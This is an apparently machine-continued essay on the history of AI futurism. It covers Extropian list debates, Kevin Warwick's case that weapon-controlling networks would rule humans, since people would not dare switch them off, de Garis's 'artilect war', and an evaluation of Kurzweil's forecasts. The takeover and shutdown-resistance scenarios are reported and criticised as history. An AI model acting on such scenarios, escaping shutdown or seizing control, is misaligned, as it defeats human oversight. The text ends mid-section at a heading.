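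In *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), Finney noted that the equations resembled some he had recently posted to the list. He did not accuse Moravec of copying him, and there is no sign that either man borrowed from the other. Moravec dated his page February 1999, and the assumption that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power is simple enough for two people to try independently. Finney also pointed out that this proportion is unlikely to last, because of diminishing returns and the effort wasted on coordinating more and more computers. A contributor to *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection Hanson compiled, had said that "a simple resistive term" would make any singularity non-singular.

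Vinge's message of 1998 is just as inconclusive. He used the terms hard and soft takeoff seven years before his talk at the Accelerating Change conference, but nothing in the message suggests that he learned them from the list. He did say that two possibilities had come to impress him since 1993. One was that people and machines might gradually form a single superorganism called Metaman. That idea came from a book by Gregory Stock, who spoke at Extro 3, but the book was out by 1994, so Vinge could have found it without the Extropians.

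Kurzweil gave the Extropians the most generous acknowledgement. He opened *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) by calling More one of the "earliest pioneers" in exploring accelerating technology and transhumanism. This was part of a courteous first question to a guest, and Kurzweil did not name anything he had learned from More. The scientists also did not need the Extropians to find one another's work. Moravec put Vinge's 1993 essay, which cited *Mind Children*, on the website that accompanied *Robot*.

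### Doubts about the machines

Some Extropians followed the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Moravec closely and grew uneasy about him. In April 1997 a subscriber forwarded Easton's (1997) *FYI:psychoceramics*, a review of the manuscript that became *Robot*, more than a year before the book appeared. When it did, Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, writing as GBurch1, recommended it as history but had misgivings about the "highly speculative last third". He thought the novelist Greg Egan had made similar ideas more entertaining.

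Finney (November 1999) pointed out in *Re: Hans Moravec* that Moravec's dates were slipping. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had expected a $10 million supercomputer with enough power for human-level AI before 2010, but now he expected human-level machines by 2040. The comparison is a little unfair because the first date was for hardware and the second was for intelligence.

The sharper worry was who would be in control. In July 1999 a subscriber called den Otter wanted to concentrate on uploading, and to upload everyone in the project at the same moment so that at least some people had a chance. He was surprised that so many fierce libertarians were eager "to throw themselves at the mercy of some machine". In *RE: longevity vs singularity*, Brown (1999) replied that uploading was much harder than its supporters realised, and that they would do better to work on links between brains and computers.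 Brown's objection was practical, and he did not explain why people who distrusted governments should trust a superhuman machine.

In January 2001 the list had a thread called "Disquieting transhumanism: quotes from Moravec". Fehlinger had said that Moravec painted some scary pictures, and another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, doubted that the Exes in *Robot* would lie in wait for newcomers from Earth. In *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, Fehlinger (2001) quoted the relevant passages from the book.

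Five months later, at Extro 5, Yudkowsky and Sandberg sat on a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence". The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped sponsor the conference. In its introduction to the conference, the Extropy Institute acknowledged that artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies had dangers, but it devoted most of the text to a "cultural counter-offensive" against people who wanted to restrain those technologies.

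## Roboticists who forecast machine rule or war over machines, 1997 to 2005

In August 1997 Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the Extropians' mailing list about a *Wired* interview with Hugo de Garis, an Australian who was trying to build an artificial brain at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. De Garis's forecast was grimmer than Moravec's. He expected people to go to war with one another over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves. Earlier that year Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) at the University of Reading, had predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would end up ruling people.

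Warwick and de Garis both held research posts and built hardware. They also had transhumanist hopes. Warwick wanted to upgrade his own body, and de Garis wanted godlike machines to exist.

### Warwick's case for machine rule

Warwick left school at 16 to become an apprentice at British Telecom and was a professor by 32. By 2000 he had written more than 300 research papers, according to a profile in Times Higher Education. In 1999 Salon described him as the futurist the British news was most likely to quote.

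In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) summarised his argument the day after the book came out. He concluded that humans dominate other animals through intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. He argued that machines are continually becoming more intelligent, can overtake people without being conscious or thinking as people do, and can spread decisions across a network. He accepted that a network unable to act on the physical world could take over little more than banking and trade, so he considered weapons. If two enemies each let a network respond to attacks automatically, he argued, either network might fire first, and the more intelligent one would win.

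Warwick thought people would not dare to use Turing's remedy of turning off the power, because switching off their own side's machines in a war would leave them very vulnerable. He expected people to become slaves, with "human farms" and perhaps human pets.

One of Warwick's own examples implies that intelligence alone does not bring dominance, which counts against his starting point. He wrote that if someone were born with 1,000 times the normal brain power, other people could probably drown that person in the Thames and sleep soundly. His argument therefore depends on its later steps, in which people give machines control of weapons and then rely on them too much to switch them off. This danger is more plausible, but people could refuse to do either. Warwick also did not explain why machines so superior to people would want human slaves.

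In *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew (1999) reviewed a revised edition of Warwick's book for the journal *Kybernetes*. He was broadly sympathetic and expected most people in AI and computing to be so too. But he noticed that Warwick usually equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it nearly a tautology that the most intelligent will dominate. Warwick had also pointed out that a brain has little room to grow, while networks of machines can expand indefinitely. Andrew thought this was the wrong comparison, because a breakaway group of machines would have to fight human brains working together with loyal machines, which made a takeover look rather less likely.

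This answer depends on enough machines staying loyal, which Warwick doubted. Andrew concluded that Warwick was "jumping the gun" in expecting a deliberate takeover soon. Andrew worried more about people using intelligent machines in their wars, or depending on a reliable system until they hit an unforeseen bug.

### The Seven Dwarfs

Warwick's main evidence came from a family of small mobile robots at Reading called the Seven Dwarfs. Andrew described several generations of these robots, which avoided obstacles, looked for a recharging station when they needed one, and learned to do both better. Later versions exchanged simple signals so that they behaved as a group, and some improved over successive generations in a rough imitation of natural selection. In another experiment, a robot at Reading learned to move around without collisions, then sent what it had learned over the internet to a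 robot in Buffalo, New York.

The publishers of *March of the Machines* described this work much more dramatically. On its page for the American edition, University of Illinois Press credits Warwick with robots that "behave as they wish with regard to human beings". The description of the 1997 edition claimed that his robots had the brain power of a wasp and that one with the brain power of a cat would follow soon. It also said that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, but none had come close by 2007.

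The experiments support the modest claim that a machine can acquire behaviour nobody wrote into it line by line, but they are much weaker evidence for machine rule. Warwick thought the threat would come from machines that evolved a goal of self-preservation or were given one by people. A robot that seeks its charger protects its own operation, but only because its designers wanted it to. Andrew agreed that physical robots can teach researchers things a simulation would miss, since it is easy to make a simulated world too tidy. But he thought Warwick underestimated how much more flexible biological adaptation was than anything machines had shown.

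### Two implants

In response, Warwick proposed joining humans to machines, and he began with himself. In August 1998 a doctor placed a small radio transmitter under the skin of his arm. Computers at Reading detected it as he moved around the building, and they opened doors or switched on lights for him. Warwick said he mainly wanted to test what the body would accept and how easily a useful signal would come out.

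The second implant was more ambitious. Warwick, Gasson and colleagues reported the results in *The application of implant technology for cybernetic systems* (*Archives of Neurology*, 2003). On 14 March 2002 surgeons inserted an array of 100 tiny electrodes into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, where it stayed until 18 June. The team could use 25 of the electrodes at a time. Signals from the nerve operated an artificial hand, and force and slip sensors on the hand stimulated the nerve, so that Warwick, blindfolded, could feel what the hand was doing and adjust its grip.

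Warwick (2007) later told an audience that he had driven a wheelchair directly from neural signals, but his nerve worked only as a single switch. A controller stepped through the possible actions in order, and a nerve signal stopped it at the one he wanted. The team found no infection and no noticeable loss of feeling or movement in his hand. They removed the array because its connection through the skin was wearing out.

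These are respectable medical results, although they come from one healthy volunteer who was also the lead author. They suggest that an electrode array can last three months in a human nerve and carry useful signals in both directions, which matters for people who have lost a hand.

Warwick's wife Irena also had electrodes inserted in her arm. In *Thought communication and control* (2004), Warwick, Gasson and colleagues described an internet link between two people's nervous systems. Collins, a reporter for the *New Zealand Herald*, wrote that when Warwick lifted his finger, Irena felt something like a bolt of lightning run down her palm. When she moved her hand three times, Warwick felt three pulses. Warwick called this the first purely electronic communication "from brain to brain".

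Other researchers disputed that Warwick's experiment had linked two brains. Defense One's *Actual Telepathy Is One Step Closer to the Battlefield* (2014) reports an objection from Giulio Ruffini, who worked on a later brain-to-brain experiment, that Warwick's signals passed through the peripheral nerves and the hand. Christopher James of the University of Southampton credited Warwick with communication between nervous systems but claimed the first true brain-to-brain link for himself. Both men had a stake in this distinction, but it is accurate. The signal between the Warwicks was also closer to a tap on the arm than to a thought. The team's subtitle, "a first step using radiotelegraphy", compares it to a telegraph.

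Warwick nevertheless considered such links central to human survival. In 1997 his publisher said he wanted an urgent anti-proliferation treaty for dangerous robots. By the time of his next book on the subject, *QI: The Quest for Intelligence* (2001), he believed people's only hope was to become cyborgs, part human and part machine, according to *Slaves of the machines* in Times Higher Education. *I, Cyborg*, from University of Illinois Press, presents his own surgery as the first practical step.

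Warwick's cyborg plan does not seem to escape his original argument. If machines win because they can expand without limit and a brain cannot, a cyborg is still limited by its brain. A person with a fast connection might direct powerful machines for a while, but eventually the machines would do better without waiting for the person. Moravec had proposed uploading to avoid this problem. Warwick's plan works only if the human part contributes something the machines continue to need.

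### The argument over the Christmas lectures

Warwick's colleagues openly expressed their irritation when the Royal Institution in London chose him to give its 2000 Christmas lectures, which it has held for young people since 1825. Colton (2000) wrote *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* on behalf of the committee that ran Britain's largest AI society, the AISB. He called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to predict the future as astrologers use astronomy. He gave the same label to Penrose, a sceptic about machine intelligence.

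Colton's best objection was that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have had the same effect as the 1998 chip, and that the stunt trivialised important implants such as pacemakers. A badge could have operated the doors and lights, but it cannot test whether a body will accept an implant. Colton also argued that Warwick was no spokesman for AI because his opinions were far from the majority view in the field. Colton cited no survey, and Andrew had a different impression of how people in the field would react, at least to Warwick's general approach.

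Colton did not examine any step of the argument for machine rule. He explained that AI researchers avoided predicting the long-term future, partly to discourage people like Warwick, and worked instead on proving theorems, harmonising melodies and beating chess grandmasters. This was a reasonable way to protect the field's reputation, but it left public discussion of superhuman machines to people who enjoyed publicity and gave worried readers no professional answer to Warwick's point about weapons.

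Times Higher Education reported that the committee had considered complaining to advertising regulators about the Royal Institution's description of Warwick as an AI expert, but decided against it. Members were still considering a "robots won't rule" conference. Warwick replied that the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science". Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, called him a respected academic and a good communicator. Winter had received 28 complaints, some of which looked remarkably similar, and thought a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin".

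Susan Greenfield, who headed the Royal Institution, was more cautious. In a letter to people who complained, printed in The Register's *Waking up to Warwick* (2000), she wrote that she was taking their comments seriously but could not reverse the decision, and that Christmas lecturers often spoke outside their own research. The Register also printed anonymous complaints, but these are weak evidence of what Warwick's profession thought, because it did not name the sources and had mocked him for a year. One of them, a former student at Reading, said he was removing "cybernetics" from his CV because a job interviewer had taken his degree for fiction.

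Others defended the lectures, including a parent who attended all of them and told Times Higher Education that they were balanced and thought-provoking. Warwick generally answered his critics that it is arrogant to assume humans will always be more intelligent than machines. That is a fair reply to Penrose, but Colton had objected instead to Warwick's confidence about what machines would do and to the stunts that advertised it.

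### What CAM-Brain tried to build

In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis described the first three years of an attempt to evolve an artificial brain instead of designing one. The brain was to consist of thousands of small neural networks, called modules. These would grow inside a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that repeatedly change state according to a fixed rule and the states of their neighbours.

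To make a module, a person decided what it should do. A computer generated many random sets of growth instructions, grew a circuit from each, and scored how well the circuits did the job. It kept the best circuits, combined and altered their instructions, and repeated the process until one worked well enough, without anyone needing to understand how. Vinge had suggested roughly this method at the 1993 NASA panel.

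The main obstacle was speed, because each module required tens of thousands of trials. The group's early hardware updated 200 million cells per second. De Garis and Michael Korkin then designed the CAM-Brain Machine, which used chips whose circuits software can rewire. De Garis (1997) promised more than 100 billion cells per second in *Maximizing Evolution Speed & CAM-Brain Machine*, an announcement that a subscriber forwarded to the Extropians. The machine reached ATR in May 1999. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) put its speed at 150 billion cells per second in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, 750 times as fast as the earlier hardware. It could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second.

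This was a real engineering advance, but the project had promised a brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Broderick (1997) checked the schedule for the Extropians in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, and reported that de Garis said he already had 10 million neurons and expected to finish on time. In 2000 de Garis and colleagues gave the machine's capacity as 32,000 modules and 40 million neurons, 4 per cent of the target. A later paper raised the neuron count to 75 million.

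At one second each, the machine could evolve all 32,000 modules in about nine hours, but people still had the harder job of designing the whole brain. They had to specify the function of every module and plan how to connect them. If this took an hour per module, one person would need about 16 working years, and would have to know which 32,000 functions add up to a mind.

In 2000, de Garis left ATR for Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels. ATR closed his old laboratory in February 2001, and Starlab went bankrupt the same year. He moved to Utah State University and later to China, where he received a grant of about $436,000 in 2008 to build another artificial brain.

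### A war between people

De Garis first forecast war before the CAM-Brain project began, so he did not base the forecast on its results. He wrote the first version, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), in May 1989, about four years before he began at ATR. He expected computers with millions or billions of artificial neurons within one or two generations, and he thought that the question of what to do about still more powerful machines would come to dominate world politics. Part of his vocabulary came from the scientific lineage, since the paper's subtitle uses Good's term, "the Ultra Intelligent Machine".

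De Garis expanded the idea in *The Artilect War* (2001), which became a book in 2005. An "artilect" is an artificial intellect, and a paper he presented at a 2008 conference gives artilects mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He expected humanity to divide into three groups over them: "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects; "Terrans", who would oppose building them; and "Cyborgs", who would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Warwick was a Cyborg by this definition.

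In the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis argued that nobody could rule out that artilects would turn hostile, because they might come to regard humans as pests. Terrans would therefore see building one as risking the whole species, and would feel justified in killing Cosmists who insisted on going ahead, to save everyone else. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves. De Garis estimated that about 200 million people had died for political reasons in the twentieth century. He extended that trend to the weapons of the late twenty-first century and projected billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath".

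Unlike Warwick's forecast, in which machines subdue people, de Garis's describes a war between people that could kill billions before any artilect existed. His reasoning about motives is the stronger part of the forecast. Someone who believes that a project may kill everyone has a reason to stop it by force, and its builders have a reason to prepare for that. But the two sides could also agree on limits and inspect each other's laboratories.

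The death toll estimate is much weaker. It extrapolates from past wars and does not depend on anything about artilects. No war since 1945 has been as deadly as the Second World War, despite nuclear weapons, so better weapons do not automatically produce more deaths. The scenario also assumes that the Terrans have time to organise. According to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, de Garis placed the war in the second half of this century, after a long public quarrel. The Terrans would not have that time if progress came as suddenly as in Vinge's hard takeoff.

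Transhumanists who read de Garis disputed his forecast of war more than his forecast of the machines. Finney compared him with Moravec, whose machines also left Earth but at first did not disturb its people. *Transhumanism's Dark Side* (Abbott, 2012) discusses the transhumanist Giulio Prisco's view that Cosmists would not start the fighting, because education and civilisation were gradually making people gentler. That view does not answer de Garis's argument, in which the Terrans attack first. The religious studies professor Robert Geraci described de Garis's book as a religious apocalypse.

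### Why they kept building

In his *New Statesman* review of *March of the Machines*, John Durant wondered why Warwick continued his research if he believed his own thesis. Warwick had written that machines would certainly become more intelligent, and if that is true, one professor's resignation would change very little. But he could not consistently use inevitability to excuse his own work while asking governments to stop other people's, because a treaty against dangerous robots makes sense only if people can still prevent them.

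De Garis's position was more consistent but more disturbing. He argued both sides at length in his book and concluded that he was a Cosmist. He thought godlike machines were worth building even though the conflict over them might kill billions of people and the machines might then exterminate humanity.

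## Ray Kurzweil from inventor to forecaster at Google

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that by the end of the twenty-first century machines would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence, a claim about as large as the one de Garis made for artilects. Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines rather than fight a war over them, and he thought the resulting civilisation would still be human.

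### The inventor

In high school Kurzweil wrote a program that composed music in the style of classical composers, which got him onto the television show *I've Got a Secret* in 1965. He later invented the first scanner that could read text in any typeface. To make it useful to blind people, he directed the development of a flatbed scanner and a speech synthesiser. The resulting Kurzweil Reading Machine of 1976 read printed pages aloud. Most of these details come from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, in which the science journalist John Rennie attacked Kurzweil's forecasts but called his genius "beyond dispute".

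A critic's praise of Kurzweil is better evidence than conference organisers' biographies of him, though they agree on the main facts. MIT Technology Review's *Ray Kurzweil* also lists a synthesiser that could recreate the sound of a grand piano, and commercial large-vocabulary speech recognition software. Adweek's *Computing Legend Ray Kurzweil to Join Google* reports that President Clinton gave him the National Medal of Technology.

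Reading text and recognising speech both depend on pattern recognition, and Kurzweil thought most of the brain's work did also. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* revisits an interview in which he guessed that 80 to 90 per cent of the brain handles pattern recognition and learning skills. He also complained that people stop calling something AI once it works, and gave the example of machine vision, by then a $300 million business.

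Kurzweil started forecasting for business reasons. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explains that most inventions fail because the inventor gets the timing wrong. He therefore collected data on how quickly technologies were improving, so that he could design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. This required looking only a few years ahead, but in his books he used the same method to forecast a century ahead.

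### Four books, a university and a job

*The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ends with machines more intelligent than people, and Kurzweil later wrote that he had found it difficult to look beyond that point. He no longer hesitated in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045. He kept that date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*.

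He also founded Singularity University in California with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. In 2010 it charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training and $25,000 for a ten-week course. Google helped fund the university, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Hires Ray Kurzweil as Director of Engineering*.

In December 2012 Kurzweil announced that he would join Google. *Ray Kurzweil joins Google as Director of Engineering* (2012) quotes him as saying he would work on machine learning and language processing. Google almost certainly knew about his other interests. The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012) described him as a recognised advocate of transhumanism.

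But the appointment does not show that Google shared his views. Silicon UK reported that Google gave little detail about the job, and the talk of making "unrealistic" visions real came from Kurzweil. Google also had obvious uses for language processing, and he had been selling speech recognition for years. Google's support for Singularity University is slightly better evidence of interest in his ideas, though a company can pay for courses on fast-moving technology without accepting a date for the singularity.

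By 2024 his title was "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary", which suggests that his public role had become part of the job. It is unclear whether he still holds that job. The agency page *Ray Kurzweil* (Speakers Associates) dates his time at Google from 2012 to 2025, but his publisher's page, *Ray Kurzweil* (Penguin Random House), still places him there. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) mentions only that he advises Subsense, a company working on links between brains and computers.

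### Calculating when a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that progress speeds up in any process that uses its latest results to produce the next ones. For instance, engineers design new computers on existing computers, so better machines help them make further improvements sooner. In an interview for the Computer History Museum (2013), Kurzweil said the growth in computing shows up in what a dollar buys, such as instructions per second or bits of memory.

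Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He published the same figures in Scientific American's *Merging of mind and machine*. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of this curve, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and another took over.

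The hardware forecast needs an estimate of the brain, a starting price and a doubling time. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He fitted this formula to his data for the number of calculations per second, S, that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11, or 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The brain estimate is 8 million times as large, and 8 million is about 2 multiplied by itself 23 times. At one doubling a year, $1,000 would therefore buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, which is the date Kurzweil gives. (In his formula the doubling time actually shrinks, from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023.)

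As with Moravec's forecast, changing the estimate of the brain's computing power barely changes the date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil lowered the estimate to 10^16 but acknowledged that simulating every neuron in detail might take 10^19. By the same formula, the higher figure would delay the date only until about 2031.

The doubling time matters much more. The original calculation would give 2034 with a doubling time of 18 months and 2046 with one of two years. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the fastest growth in the record continuing for another quarter century.

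Kurzweil tried to explain why it should. He used the same two quantities as Moravec, knowledge (W) and computing power (V), but assumed V is proportional to W. If computers add knowledge in proportion to their power, then dW/dt = cW, and knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises and the curve becomes a double exponential, like the one in his formula.

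Kurzweil also considered equations that, like Moravec's, reach infinity at a fixed date. He rejected them because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. But his own equations still leave out diminishing returns, which Finney had raised as an objection to Moravec's.

### From hardware to 2029 and 2045

None of this arithmetic produces the 2029 date. Kurzweil wrote that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he agreed that the software was the more controversial part. The six years from 2023 to 2029 are in effect an allowance for software.

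Of the two ways he described of getting the software, he found copying the brain's design more compelling. Researchers would slice and scan frozen brains, improve the scanners that work from outside the skull, and eventually send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. A timetable in Computerwoche has computers simulating the entire human brain by 2025. But he expected the robots only by 2030, so a machine built from their scans could hardly be ready in 2029.

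The other way was to train large neural networks, programs loosely modelled on networks of brain cells, until they could learn from written documents by themselves. Most progress in AI so far has come this way. TechRadar attributes the sudden usefulness of current systems largely to scale and falling costs. This supports Kurzweil's view that cheap computing matters a great deal, but not his view that engineers would advance AI by reverse engineering the brain.

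Kurzweil has also made his prediction for 2029 more ambitious. In 2005 he predicted a computer that could pass for a person in conversation, and he has a $20,000 bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He now also predicts, for the same year, a machine that can do everything any human can do. He could win the bet and still be wrong about the larger claim, since a program that converses perfectly might be unable to run a laboratory or repair a roof.

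At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, Kurzweil said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would certainly arrive by 2029. *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026), a report for the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, adds that he admitted the definition could be vague. His date, once far outside expert forecasts, is now near the early end of this year's range.

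Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 depends on machines reaching human-level intelligence by 2029 and on more hardware. He argued that a machine with human-level intelligence would "necessarily soar past it" because it would be faster, forget nothing and share what it learned. For example, his team had spent years training one computer to recognise speech, and anyone could then download the finished patterns in seconds. He expected people to keep up by connecting their brains to such machines.

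His appendix does not calculate a figure for 2045, but by its formula $1,000 would then buy about 2.4 × 10^24 calculations per second. The world was already spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which at the 2045 price would buy roughly 24 million times the capacity of all human brains together. If spending also grew by about 10 per cent a year for 40 years, the total would approach the billionfold increase he predicts.

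This measures computing power, and would measure intelligence only if software and brain implants turned that power into intelligence. The size of the predicted increase also seems less settled than its date. Mediafax quotes him as telling the *Guardian* that intelligence would grow a millionfold by 2045, a thousandth of the increase in his better-known prediction.

### How the forecasts scored

Kurzweil has graded his own forecasts. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and judged one of them simply wrong. By October he had counted 147 and judged three wrong. He scored a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, arguing that the book had made predictions by decade.

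Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the same forecasts into 172 statements and had volunteers rate each from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". Nine volunteers worked with him directly, and others used Youtopia, a website for volunteer tasks. In a later exercise, 34 people rated 105 of the book's statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, separately checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia that Diamandis had cited as proof of his accuracy.

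| Assessor | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (12% "partially correct") |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 (Slashdot) | 105 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu, various dates | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not given |

The scores differ mainly because people read the predictions differently. Kurzweil predicted that computer displays in 2009 would project images directly onto the eyes. He counted this as correct because some such displays existed, and noted that he had never said they would be common. But he had said that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he counted that as correct too. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey projecting that even in 2015 such chips would make up only about 6 per cent of the non-memory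 semiconductor market.

Counting the predictions is also a problem. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a failed prediction received half credit.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". This seems fair for his predictions for 2009, because most were specific enough that a random guess would usually have failed. But nobody has scored comparable ten-year forecasts made by an ordinary engineer in 1999, so it is hard to tell how much the law of accelerating returns contributed to his accuracy.

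One reader of Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had done better on software, such as speech recognition and translation, than on hardware and biology. If so, the theory did worst on hardware, the subject it describes most exactly. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the same book as one of its five case studies, along with the Dartmouth workshop and Searle's Chinese Room.

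### Milestones, brains and curves

Kurzweil extends his law beyond computers. He lists the first cells, the Cambrian explosion of animal life, *Homo sapiens*, fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and notes that the gaps between such events keep shrinking. He concludes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

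Kurzweil chose the events himself, which weakens the argument. People know recent history in much more detail than ancient history, so almost any list of milestones will crowd together towards the present, even if important changes happen at a steady rate. Progress, unlike computing, has no unit of measurement. Kurzweil's best answer is that information technologies can be measured precisely, which is true, but it supports only the part of his argument about those technologies.

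He seems to have retreated to that part. In 2001 he wrote that the law applied to "all of technology", but in 2010 he wrote that it applied only to information technologies. He gave razors as an example of an exception, since they had gone from one blade to four but were "not (yet) an information technology". This makes the law hard to test, because he can always explain slow progress in a field by saying that the field has not yet become an information technology.

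In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year annually. Luu found that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that life expectancy was rising at a roughly steady or slowing rate. In 2016 Kurzweil predicted that annual gains would exceed a year by 2029, and in April 2026 he moved the date to 2032.

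Neuroscientists and AI researchers have objected that nobody knows how to reverse engineer a brain, and Rennie complains that Kurzweil dismisses this by appealing to acceleration. Kurzweil partly answered the objection by pointing out that critics had once expected the human genome project to take thousands of years, but it finished slightly early because sequencing kept getting faster. Brain scanners are improving too. But genome researchers only had to read a sequence of letters, while researchers with a complete brain scan would still have to work out what the parts do, and Kurzweil has no growth curve for progress on that problem.

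Luu objects that Kurzweil looks at the shape of a curve and ignores what produces it. Around 2001, chip makers were briefly beating their industry's roadmap, which made growth look faster than exponential. Luu, who followed the roadmaps at the time, recalls that engineers generally knew this pace could not last. They also expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and lecturers were already teaching this to undergraduates.

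Kurzweil had already predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, would take over. He argued that when one method runs out, researchers come under pressure to find the next. He was right that this had happened four times. But pressure does not guarantee a replacement, and his prediction for 2023 depended on one that arrived on time and improved even faster.

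### What he told the Extropians about danger

In February 2001, J. R. Molloy posted Kurzweil's full essay to the Extropians' mailing list in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*. Kurzweil had opened the essay by promising readers $40 trillion. Another subscriber, signing as Hal (presumably Hal Finney), wrote that the money had not arrived but that he thought it was "a pretty good essay anyway".

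Four months later Kurzweil opened the group's fifth conference in San Jose. Reason's *Live from Extro-5* describes his talk to an audience of about 150. He predicted that by 2020 enough computing power to emulate a brain would cost about $1,000, and that by 2030 devices in the bloodstream would connect brains to outside resources. By 2040, he said, the biological part of a person's thinking would not be very important.

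The talk brought a well-known inventor into direct contact with an organised transhumanist group, but it is not evidence that Kurzweil got his ideas from the Extropians. He was previewing his next book and had already published two on the subject, and the Extropians had read his essay before he arrived. His estimate of the brain resembles the one in their FAQ, but both use round numbers that anyone could have looked up.

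Kurzweil spent much of the talk answering Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted people to give up some kinds of biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil usually defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were a century away, but he rejected Joy's solution. He told the Extropians that the good and the dangerous technologies "are the same ones", since whatever cures cancer might also help someone make a biological weapon. He wanted people to develop defences instead.

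Kurzweil's model was the computer virus. Experts had predicted that viruses would make networks unusable, but antivirus software had reduced them to a nuisance. He expected people to work much harder to defend against anything that might kill them.

The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks. Antivirus companies can usually study an attack after it happens and send out a fix, which works because users survive the attack and can install it. An engineered disease might kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine. Computer viruses also do not think, and it is much harder to defend against an opponent that thinks better than the defenders do.

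Kurzweil said less about that kind of opponent. In the 2001 essay he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug". Yet he expected superhuman machines to seem to ordinary people like "transcendent servants" who would satisfy human wishes with a trivial part of their power. He seems to have relied on the machines' human origins to keep them respectful, much as Minsky did when he called robots our children, but he did not explain how engineers would ensure that respect.

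Kurzweil has changed his mind very little. In April 2026, he reportedly accepted that AI might cause unemployment and other harm, but expected the benefits to outweigh it and said defences against misuse would become more sophisticated. When Fortune asked that November whether people should merge their brains with AI, he said that expanding how they think is "the definition of humans". On the same page, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that after enough changes the person who remains may not be you, and that people might unknowingly end their lives this way.

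## The Stanford symposium of April 2000 and Bill Joy's warning

Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" was the cover story of *Wired* in April 2000. On April 1, he defended his views at a Stanford University symposium where Kurzweil and Moravec also spoke. Kurzweil answered Joy at the Extropian conference of 2001, 14 months into their argument.

### An alarm based on optimists' forecasts

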